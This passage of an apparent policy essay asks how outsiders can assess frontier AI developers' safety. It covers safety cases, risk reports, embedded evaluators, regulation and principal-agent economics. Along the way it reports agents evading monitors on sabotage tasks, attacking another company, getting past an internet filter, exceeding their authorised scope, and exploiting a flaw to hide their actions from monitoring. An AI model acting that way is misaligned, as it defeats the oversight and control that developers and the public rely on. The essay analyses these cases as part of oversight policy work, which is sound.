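- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

If the reasoning can't be detected, a clean record in internal use is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI has found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors on sabotage tasks when testers tell it to try.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted

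OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that developers could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to foresee. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

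The technical part of OpenAI's proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep unalterable records of agents' activity. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block progress. On the operational side, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto a training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

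Most of these are instructions about method. A developer could store every record safely and still be unable to show that its model is safe to train further, so a safety case would also need evidence that the precautions work. The blocking thresholds come closer to a standard for results, if the developer sets them strictly. The guidelines also don't cover the use of a finished model by staff or customers. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before release to customers.

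Anthropic publishes arguments of this kind in its Risk Reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that an earlier version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes rules for the timing, contents, redaction and outside review of Risk Reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, has had the power to request an outside review and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers.

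The February report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is structured much like the invoice case. Its chapter on sabotage by AI models defines the threat, identifies the relevant models, and then argues through numbered claims. One claim concerns what to expect before looking at test results, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing models with coherent or subtle misalignment. Another concerns the alignment assessment, where Anthropic reports no dangerous coherent goals but some misalignment in limited contexts. The two claims support each other, because a test that finds nothing is more reassuring when there was little reason to expect a problem. But both can fail if a new training method makes misalignment more likely and harder to detect.

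The August report is 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, because Anthropic disclosed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He came away with a moderately better opinion of the company, presuming that it had not silently left out the worst.

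## The case for inspecting decisions and procedures

A tester might find, a few days before a model's release, that the model sometimes switches off the program that monitors it. The company's safety budget would be the same whether managers canceled the release or ignored the finding. Its accident record wouldn't change until customers used the model, and perhaps not for years after that. An outsider would learn more by finding out who heard about the problem, whether any of them could have stopped the release, and what they did.

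People who prefer process evidence argue that outsiders can't learn much about a company from its spending, which is too indirectly related to risk, or from serious harm, which is too rare. They would read the company's procedures, check whether staff follow them, and look most closely at times when following them was expensive.

### Management-based regulation

Regulators in other industries have faced the same difficulty. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three ways to regulate a firm. The regulator can prescribe a method, require a result, or require the firm to analyse its own risks, plan against them and follow the plan. The paper calls the third approach management-based regulation. Prescribing a method works where firms are similar enough for one method to suit them all, and requiring a result works where the regulator can measure it. Management-based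 regulation suits industries where neither condition holds.

Food safety is one of their examples. A fish processor and a juice maker face different hazards, and an inspector can't test every fillet and bottle for bacteria. American rules therefore require each firm to work out where contamination could enter its process, monitor those points and keep records for inspectors.

Results are hard to measure in frontier AI, since no regulator can observe the probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe next year. But the firms may be similar enough for one method to suit them all, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they do so in broadly similar ways. The better argument against prescribing a method is that methods go out of date within months, as OpenAI's reliance on sandboxes did.

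A firm's own staff carry out the analysis under this kind of rule, and they know the product better than any inspector. They also have reasons to conclude that a planned release can go ahead, so the regulator needs some way to tell whether the analysis is serious or was shaped to allow the release.

### Costly decisions as evidence

Outsiders learn little from a written procedure until following it requires the company to give something up. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that in a given year 60 per cent of careful companies would delay a model for safety reasons, but only 10 per cent of careless ones would. A delay should then raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that the company is careful from 50 to 86 per cent. If instead 40 per cent of careless companies would announce safety delays, because their chips arrived late or because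 the announcement pleases investors, the estimate should rise only to 60 per cent. The value of a delay as evidence therefore depends heavily on the reasons for it.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage of Amodei's essay that explains why Anthropic postponed pre-training. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, so it moved the start from November to January. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up about half of it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company says it will wait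 longer if necessary.

The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones is much less of a burden. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. If Anthropic finished such a model every three months, the wait would take up about 15 per cent of the cycle, and researchers could keep using the previous model during it. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. At that pace of development, a 90-day wait would last almost until the next model was ready.

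OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

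A company whose agents have just broken into another firm would be under pressure to stop, regardless of its managers' views on safety, so these pauses are weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a voluntary one would be. Business customers also may not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. But giving up a planned release is expensive, and outsiders can see whether GPT-6.1 Astra goes on sale. They could also see that Anthropic kept its Mythos model off general sale from February to June, a decision that Amodei says probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

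### Sceptical readings

Some critics regard the calls for caution as marketing. AP reported in October 2026 that some saw the September essays by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI as attempts to win over investors before the companies listed their shares. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the six-week delay. The October prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, with a warning that safety measures could slow the company and reduce its revenue. Eleven days after the shares began trading, the delay was presented as an example of responsible leadership.

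The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. If investors reward such announcements, a careless company has a reason to make them too. The delay might still reduce risk, since better security protects a model whatever the company's motive.

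A second suspicion is that Anthropic wants protection from competitors. Tech Trenches argues that a company with $81 billion from its share sale can easily afford the testing, evaluators and waiting periods that Amodei wants the law to require, while a smaller developer trying to reach the frontier would have to cover the same costs with far less money. This is a reasonable objection to the proposed law, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic's own delay was sincere. A stronger reason to doubt its sincerity is that the prospectus gave the purpose of the delay as protecting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Those weights are among the company's most valuable assets, so even a developer with no interest in public safety would want to guard them.

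The delay might also have happened anyway. Pre-training can slip because chips arrive late or an experiment fails, and a company can then describe the delay as caution. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more on 9 November. An outsider who had seen the training schedule in September and the messages about changing it could tell why the delay happened, but outsiders don't normally see these records.

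### Embedded evaluators

Risk reports don't close this gap, because the company writes them. Amodei has admitted that Anthropic is still "choosing what to include and omit" in its own reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from the August risk report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it suggested more certainty than Anthropic's own staff had.

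An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within a developer with access like an employee's. In Amodei's proposal, evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators can follow decisions about building and releasing models and speak directly to staff. In the example of the Monday release, an embedded evaluator could read the tester's message and the manager's reply.

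Evaluators used to have much less access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR described informal trials with Anthropic and OpenAI and said it did not yet have formal access arrangements. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

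Access widened during 2026. The table compares three arrangements, using details from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's own account, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| | OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | Anthropic, since October |
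|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Six METR employees |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use; about 15 interviews | Office, company hardware and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
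| Publication | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose redactions | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories; METR can challenge redactions in public |

The two researchers at OpenAI found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring system. They also found a possible way for its coding agents to escape their security limits. Budget and headcount figures would not have revealed either problem. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, and only OpenAI received their full 61-page report.

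The right to disclose redactions matters because it lets readers tell whether an account is complete. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic know that most of its best evidence is missing, but readers of the public summary about OpenAI cannot tell what, if anything, the company took out.

Even the October arrangement has gaps. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though the company says it tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He notes that large banks have whole teams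 of resident examiners. Those examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

The companies also choose their evaluators. METR takes no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business will test models and safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of the August risk report, has narrower access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

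### What laws and company policies require

Most current rules for frontier developers are management-based. They require a company to write a safety plan, follow it and report on it, but leave most of the plan's content to the company. The table sorts the main requirements by the kind of evidence they produce.

| Instrument | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter (2025, voluntary) | Write a safety framework, assign responsibilities and decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead (process); allocate appropriate staff, money and computing power to the people responsible (input); report on models (output); report serious incidents (outcome) |
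| SB 53 (California law) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and protect whistleblowers (process); publish a report with each new frontier model (output); report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days (outcome) |
| RAISE Act (New York law, in effect from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and follow it (process); report safety incidents within 72 hours (outcome) |
| SB 813 (California bill, 2025 version) | Private bodies with state approval would certify developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits (process) |
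| AB 1405 (California bill, 2025 version) | AI auditors would register with the state, which would take complaints about them (process, concerning auditors rather than developers) |
| White House Accord (2026, voluntary) | Follow safety protocols, set up internal teams to monitor progress, and work with outside auditors or evaluators (process) |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since version 3 (company policy) | Set out a roadmap of safety goals and submit some Risk Reports to outside review (process); publish the Risk Reports (output) |

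The EU Code's measure on resources comes closest to an input rule, but it sets no minimum. A developer that gave safety 2 per cent of its computing power could call that appropriate, and a regulator would have to dispute that on the facts of the case. The incident reports are the nearest thing to outcome evidence, but a company can only report what it notices, so a developer with poor monitoring may file fewer reports than a careful one.

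Under SB 53, a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow its own framework. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every half hour. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry a company more than the penalty.

The accord is looser still. It is only 308 words long, and the White House has not explained how it will monitor compliance, AP reports. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told AP that it lacks the specific guidelines on testing and reporting that companies accepted under President Biden. Even those guidelines were open to interpretation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Some people replied that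 the companies had never promised to publish on the day of release.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes something closer to a standard for results. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. But OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient, so an outsider still has to examine how it reached that decision.

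### Procedures that exist only on paper

The main objection to inspecting procedures is that a company can write the plan, hold the meetings and file the minutes without changing what it releases. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, as an inquiry found after a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006. A regulator who counts documents may even make things worse, because staff spend time writing for the regulator when they could be looking for dangers.

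Mowshowitz already sees signs of this. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he takes as proof that the company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and follow another in practice. There may be an innocent explanation, since a company that promises less in a legal document risks fewer penalties. But every developer has the same reason to promise little, and an inspector who checks only the legal document would learn little about decisions that managers make under the other one.

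A company can also rewrite a voluntary procedure that becomes inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, before training models that needed the third. When it released a model at the third level in May 2025, it had set only broad capability thresholds for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original promise. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

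Thresholds leave room for judgement even when nobody rewrites them. Anthropic's policy has one for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed it, according to a comment in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If a company maintains that it hasn't reached a threshold, the procedures that the threshold triggers don't start.

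Defenders of process evidence answer that inspectors can look beyond the documents and ask how often a review board has refused a request. If a strict board would turn down one release in ten, it would approve 20 in a row only about 12 per cent of the time, so a run that long should make an inspector suspicious. It wouldn't prove that the board is lax, because staff who expect a strict review may fix problems before they apply.

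Inspectors can also test a procedure while it is running. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which a METR staff member attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator could also, with the agreement of a few senior people, plant a false high-priority alert to see whether anyone stops the training run. A company could not pass that test with paperwork alone, but the test would not show whether managers would stop a real release worth billions of dollars, so records of actual refusals and delays still matter.

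Penalties and staff testimony make it riskier to keep a false record. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic proposal for a law with civil penalties for false statements, protection for whistleblowers, and at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the company. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. The proposal addresses much of the criticism of Anthropic's current arrangements, but Congress would have to pass it.

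Employees can often say whether a procedure is followed in practice, if they feel able to talk about it. In October, three researchers whom OpenAI had fired wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", AP reports. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, which would let employees raise such concerns without publishing them.

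## What economic theory says about monitoring effort or results

Economists have studied a version of this dispute over evidence since the 1970s, under the name "the principal-agent problem". A principal wants a job done well, but the agent who does the job knows more about it. For example, a homeowner can't check every joint in a new roof, and the builder may gain by skimping. In AI safety, the principal is the public or its regulator, and the agent is the developer. An auditor supplies the information that the principal uses to reward or punish the developer.

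Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed a simple form of the problem. The agent chooses how hard to work, and effort and luck determine the result. The principal sees the result but not the effort. If the principal pays a fixed sum, the agent has no financial reason to try. If pay depends heavily on the result, an agent who worked hard can lose a lot through bad luck, and an agent who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. A contract based on the result alone is therefore a compromise, and both sides could do better if both observed the effort.

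### When another measure helps

Holmstrom found that a second signal improves such a contract exactly when it carries information about effort that the result doesn't already carry. Write *a* for effort, *x* for the result and *y* for the new signal. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two factors, *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*). Effort then appears only in the factor that doesn't contain *y*, so anyone who knows the result learns nothing more about effort from *y*.

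His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also fail because of a part he doesn't maintain. Finding out which part broke allows a better contract, in which he earns more if the fault was outside his control.

A regulator could use a drill in the same way. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year if it puts high effort into monitoring, and a 2 per cent chance if it puts in low effort. The regulator also plants a false alert, which staff handle correctly 90 per cent of the time with high effort and 50 per cent with low effort. If the regulator initially considers high and low effort equally likely, a year without an accident would raise its estimate of the chance of high effort to only 50.3 per cent. If the developer also passed the drill, the estimate would rise to about 65 per cent. A press release announcing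 the pass would add no information, because the regulator already has the result.

This favours combining measures, including noisy ones, but an auditor can drop any measure that adds no information to the others. For example, the share of computing power that goes to safety is informative to an auditor who has only the accident record, but redundant for one who has the itemised records from which the developer calculated it.

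The result depends on several assumptions. Both sides must see the signal and agree on how likely each reading is at each level of effort, and the signal must cost nothing to collect. The agent must also dislike risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk, because such an agent can take on the whole gain or loss. No developer could take on the whole loss from a catastrophe, however, so this exception gives a regulator little reason to skip monitoring.

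Holmstrom's condition also doesn't show how much a signal is worth. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, point out that it is hard to quantify the benefit of a more precise signal and compare it with the cost. Holmstrom noted that an informative signal may not help if the principal can use only simple contracts. A regulator who can only grant or refuse a licence gains nothing from an extra measure that would never change the decision.

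Checking at random saves money. Holmstrom observed that even very rare checks can be enough if they reveal effort precisely and the principal can impose high penalties. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping security tests and the regulator checks one year in 20. The penalty must then exceed $200 million to make skipping them unprofitable. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so at that rate of checking the expected penalty for one violation would be at most $50,000.

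### When a reward on one task harms another

The 1979 model has only one kind of effort. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

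A developer's safety team could face the same choice. Suppose it has 10 units of effort to divide between doing well on published safety tests (*a*) and securing the systems it trains its models on (*b*). The reduction in risk is the square root of *a* × *b*, so neither kind of work reduces risk without the other. Outsiders see only the test score, which equals *a*.

| Effort on tests (*a*) | Effort on security (*b*) | Test score | Reduction in risk |
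|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If a regulator rewards the score, a developer that cares only about the reward moves all its effort to the tests. The score doubles and the reduction in risk falls from 5 to 0. A developer with its own reasons to prevent theft or accidents wouldn't go that far. If each unit of risk reduction is worth $4 million to it and each point on the test earns $3 million, it does best by putting 8 units of effort into tests and 2 into security. The score then rises by 60 per cent and the reduction in risk falls by 20 per cent.

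Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in a case like this, the best contract with pay linear in the measure doesn't reward the measured task. They assumed that the unmeasured task is essential, that effort moves freely between tasks, and that the agent will do some work for a fixed wage. An agent on a fixed wage doesn't mind how it divides its time, so it will follow instructions, but any reward for the measured task draws all its effort there. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, whereas commercial ones often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a bonus for speed is less likely to lead to poor work.

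A regulator can't put a frontier developer on a fixed wage, because customers and investors already reward it for more capable models. Without a reward for safety from the regulator, the developer still has a strong reason to move effort towards capability. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a principal can also encourage a task by making competing ones less attractive, and that it should restrict outside activities most tightly when it can't measure the work it wants. On this reasoning, limiting capability research could make sense because safety work is hard to measure. Amodei proposes one such limit, a mandatory wait before a new model helps to build its successor.

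A rule about inputs can also protect the neglected task. In the example, the regulator can't see how secure the training systems are, but might be able to count the people and hours that go into securing them. Requiring at least 5 units on security would restore the equal split, even with a reward on test scores. The rule would fail if the developer met the minimum with staff who did little to reduce risk.

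Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should also separate the tasks, putting the easily measured ones in one job with strong incentives and the others in a second job with weak ones. A developer could pay bonuses to the team that runs published tests and give its security team a protected budget and fixed salaries. This helps only if managers who share in the company's test bonus can't cut the security budget.

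The danger is smaller when work on one task makes the other easier. If the testers' simulated attacks reveal vulnerabilities in the training systems, a reward for testing may improve security too. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the optimal reward for the measured task is stronger in that case. An auditor therefore needs to know which kinds of safety work take staff and chips away from each other and which support each other.

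Together, the two models give an auditor reason to collect many measures but, in line with Goodhart's law, to be careful about attaching rewards to them. In his 2016 Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom described how he moved from models focused on pay for performance to a wider view, in which employees have several tasks and firms also direct them by non-financial means.

### Who knows which actions are right

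Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, links the choice between monitoring inputs and paying for results to how much the employer knows about the work. He describes a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. Head office knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most decisions there, watches what its manager does and pays him a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it leaves decisions to the local manager and ties his pay to the project's profit.

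In Prendergast's model, an agent can work on one of several tasks and knows the payoff from each, while the principal knows only how likely different payoffs are. The agent slightly prefers one task for private reasons. If the principal pays for effort and lets the agent choose freely, the agent picks its favourite. The principal can instead assign the task that looks best to it, or pay for results and let the agent choose using what it knows.

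When two tasks look equally good from outside, paying for results rather than effort brings an average gain of about 0.56 times the standard deviation of the payoffs (a measure of how widely they vary). Suppose measuring results costs $2 million more than measuring effort. If the standard deviation is $1 million, the gain is only $0.56 million, less than the extra cost. If it is $10 million, the gain is $5.6 million and paying for results is better. With three tasks, the gain rises to about 0.85 times the standard deviation, because a principal paying for effort is more likely to pick the wrong task.

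This suggests that a safety auditor should inspect precautions that experts already understand, such as restricting access to a model's weights or keeping unalterable records of what agents do. Where only the developer knows which training method works, the auditor should ask for results. A rule that developers devote a minimum share of computing power to safety research falls between the two, because it sets the category of work but lets the developer choose the projects. The developer then has a strong incentive to choose the safety research that most improves its product.

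Other work provides some evidence for Prendergast's account. The older theory predicts weaker performance pay where results depend more on luck. All three studies of sharecropping in his survey found the opposite. Among studies of company executives, three supported the older prediction, three contradicted it and five found no relationship. Franchising an outlet ties the operator's income to its results, and he also cites eight studies in which companies were more likely to franchise when direct supervision was harder. None of these studies observed which decisions a worker could make, so they are consistent with his explanation but don't establish it.

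Prendergast's conclusion depends on good measures of results, and it can reverse if uncertainty makes results easier to distort. He gives the example of a surgeon who avoids risky patients because his pay depends on patients' survival. Colleagues would notice this with routine appendectomies, but might not with experimental surgery, which has no settled standards. Advanced AI may be closer to experimental surgery. Regulators know least about the newest models, so Prendergast's basic argument would rely most on results for those models. But if the newest models are also the best at recognising tests, their results are the least reliable. He notes that monitoring both effort and results can be the best policy when uncertainty is great enough, despite the cost.

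In *Input Versus Output Monitoring*, Khalil and Lawarree (1995) find that the choice depends mainly on who keeps what is left after the agreed payments. A farmer who pays a fixed rent keeps the rest of the harvest, but if the landowner pays a farmhand a fixed wage, the landowner keeps the rest. The principal (here, the landowner) should monitor inputs if it keeps the remainder, and output if the agent (the farmer or farmhand) does. A frontier developer keeps the profit from a successful model, which points to monitoring results, but the public would bear most of the loss from a catastrophe, which points to monitoring inputs. The model doesn't cover cases where different parties take the gains and the losses, and extending it to them gives no clear answer.

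### Rules in advance and liability afterwards

A regulator could also leave the developer alone and let courts make it pay for any harm. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares this approach with a safety standard that firms must meet before any harm occurs. Each firm in the model knows how much harm it could do and decides how much to spend on care. It would spend the right amount if it expected to pay for all the harm, but it spends too little if the harm exceeds its assets or if it might escape a lawsuit. The regulator doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so it must set one standard for all of them.

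Suppose two firms could cause accidents costing $1 billion and $9 billion respectively. For each firm, the chance of an accident is 1 per cent if it spends $10 million on care, and doubling the spending halves the chance. The ideal spending is $10 million for the first firm and $30 million for the second. The best single standard is about $22 million, which is too much for the first firm and too little for the second. The table shows the two firms' total spending on care plus the expected harm, in millions of dollars, under each policy.

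| Policy | Firms expect to pay 64% of the harm | Firms expect to pay 4% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 82.0 | 208.0 |
| Standard alone | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Both, with the best standard | 81.5 | 89.4 |
| Ideal spending | 80.0 | 80.0 |

When firms expect to pay 64 per cent, liability works better than the standard because the dangerous firm spends $24 million without being required to. Adding a low standard of $10 million helps slightly, since it makes the safer firm spend a little more. When firms expect to pay only 4 per cent, liability leads them to spend just $2 million and $6 million, and all the benefit comes from the standard.

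A developer with $40 billion in assets could not pay for $1 trillion of harm, even if it was certain to be sued. Liability could still deter it from accidents costing a few billion dollars, provided that victims could trace the harm to its model. That may be difficult if, for example, a criminal used the model to plan an attack. If a catastrophe destroyed the courts, victims could not sue at all.

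Shavell's other paper of that year, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, adds the cost of administration to the comparison. Shavell (2012) explains that this cost can favour courts because a regulator checks conduct whether or not anyone comes to harm, while a court applying a negligence rule examines it only after harm. Courts therefore handle fewer cases and can examine each in more detail. This saving is a weak reason to prefer courts if the first case would be a catastrophe.

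Courts also make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits can discourage firms from doing things that benefit society. They conclude that meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from liability completely and sometimes only reduce its penalty. California's SB 813 would have offered certified developers some protection of this kind. In Shavell's model, full protection removes the dangerous firm's reason to do more than the standard requires. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends partly on whether society wants more frontier development, which is disputed.

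### Alignment

These models mostly assume that somebody knows which actions are right. In alignment research, perhaps neither the developer nor the regulator knows. Prendergast considers a case of shared ignorance, a new firm whose plans change constantly. Rewriting instructions every week would be expensive, so the firm may prefer to pay for results and let its employee adapt. But the new firm sees its revenue within months, whereas an alignment failure might stay hidden for years and then be irreversible.

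A reward for avoiding disaster would do little to fill this gap. Suppose a government promises a developer $1 billion in ten years if no catastrophe has happened by then. A careful developer has a 99 per cent chance of collecting the money, and a careless one a 90 per cent chance. Care raises the expected reward by only $90 million, worth about $35 million today at an interest rate of 10 per cent. The government would almost certainly have to pay, and most of the money would reward an outcome that was likely even without care.

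An auditor can look at results that arrive sooner, such as how often agents make unauthorised payments or try to switch off a monitor. But this brings back the multitask problem, because a developer rewarded for fixing visible failures has less reason to look for hidden ones. It seems sensible to attach rewards mainly to frequent harms that outsiders can count, to inspect precautions that experts understand, and to protect a budget for exploratory work without paying per paper. Funding exploration this way relies on researchers who would do good work for a fixed salary. Many people in alignment may be like this, but an auditor would still have to check whether their managers let them do it.

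The models don't fully support even this division of labour, because some of their assumptions don't hold for AI development. In Holmstrom's model, the principal and agent agree on the odds, but AI researchers disagree about how dangerous future models will be and which signs of danger matter. In Shavell's, the regulator knows the average harm that firms could do, but nobody has a reliable figure for an unprecedented catastrophe. The principals in these models can also set the terms on which the agent works. An auditor usually can't, and the investors and customers who pay the developer may have different goals.

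The models also concern what an agent does under a given contract, not what kind of agent it is. A person choosing an employer, or a government deciding whom to trust with a much more capable model, cares about both. If a regulator ordered every developer to postpone training by six weeks, careless developers would wait as long as careful ones, so the delay would no longer help anyone tell them apart.

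## Whether spending, staff and compute can be counted reliably

An input rule works only if an auditor can count the input. OpenAI's 2023 pledge is the best test so far, because the company named a percentage of its computing power and a number of years. People still disagree about whether it kept the pledge.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which would study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) words the team's compute pledge in two ways. The opening paragraph introduces the team and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". A later passage dedicates the same 20 per cent, spread over four years, to "solving the problem of superintelligence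 alignment". OpenAI called the team its main bet on basic research, but said it expected many teams to contribute.

The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Readers could easily miss this limit. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI would dedicate 20 per cent of the compute power "it has secured over the next four years", which could mean a fifth of everything the company acquired until 2027. Leike also left out the date when he said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", in a tweet that appears in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

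OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

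Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment. The sources agreed that there was a shortage but disagreed about its cause. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned. Another said it had existed from the start.

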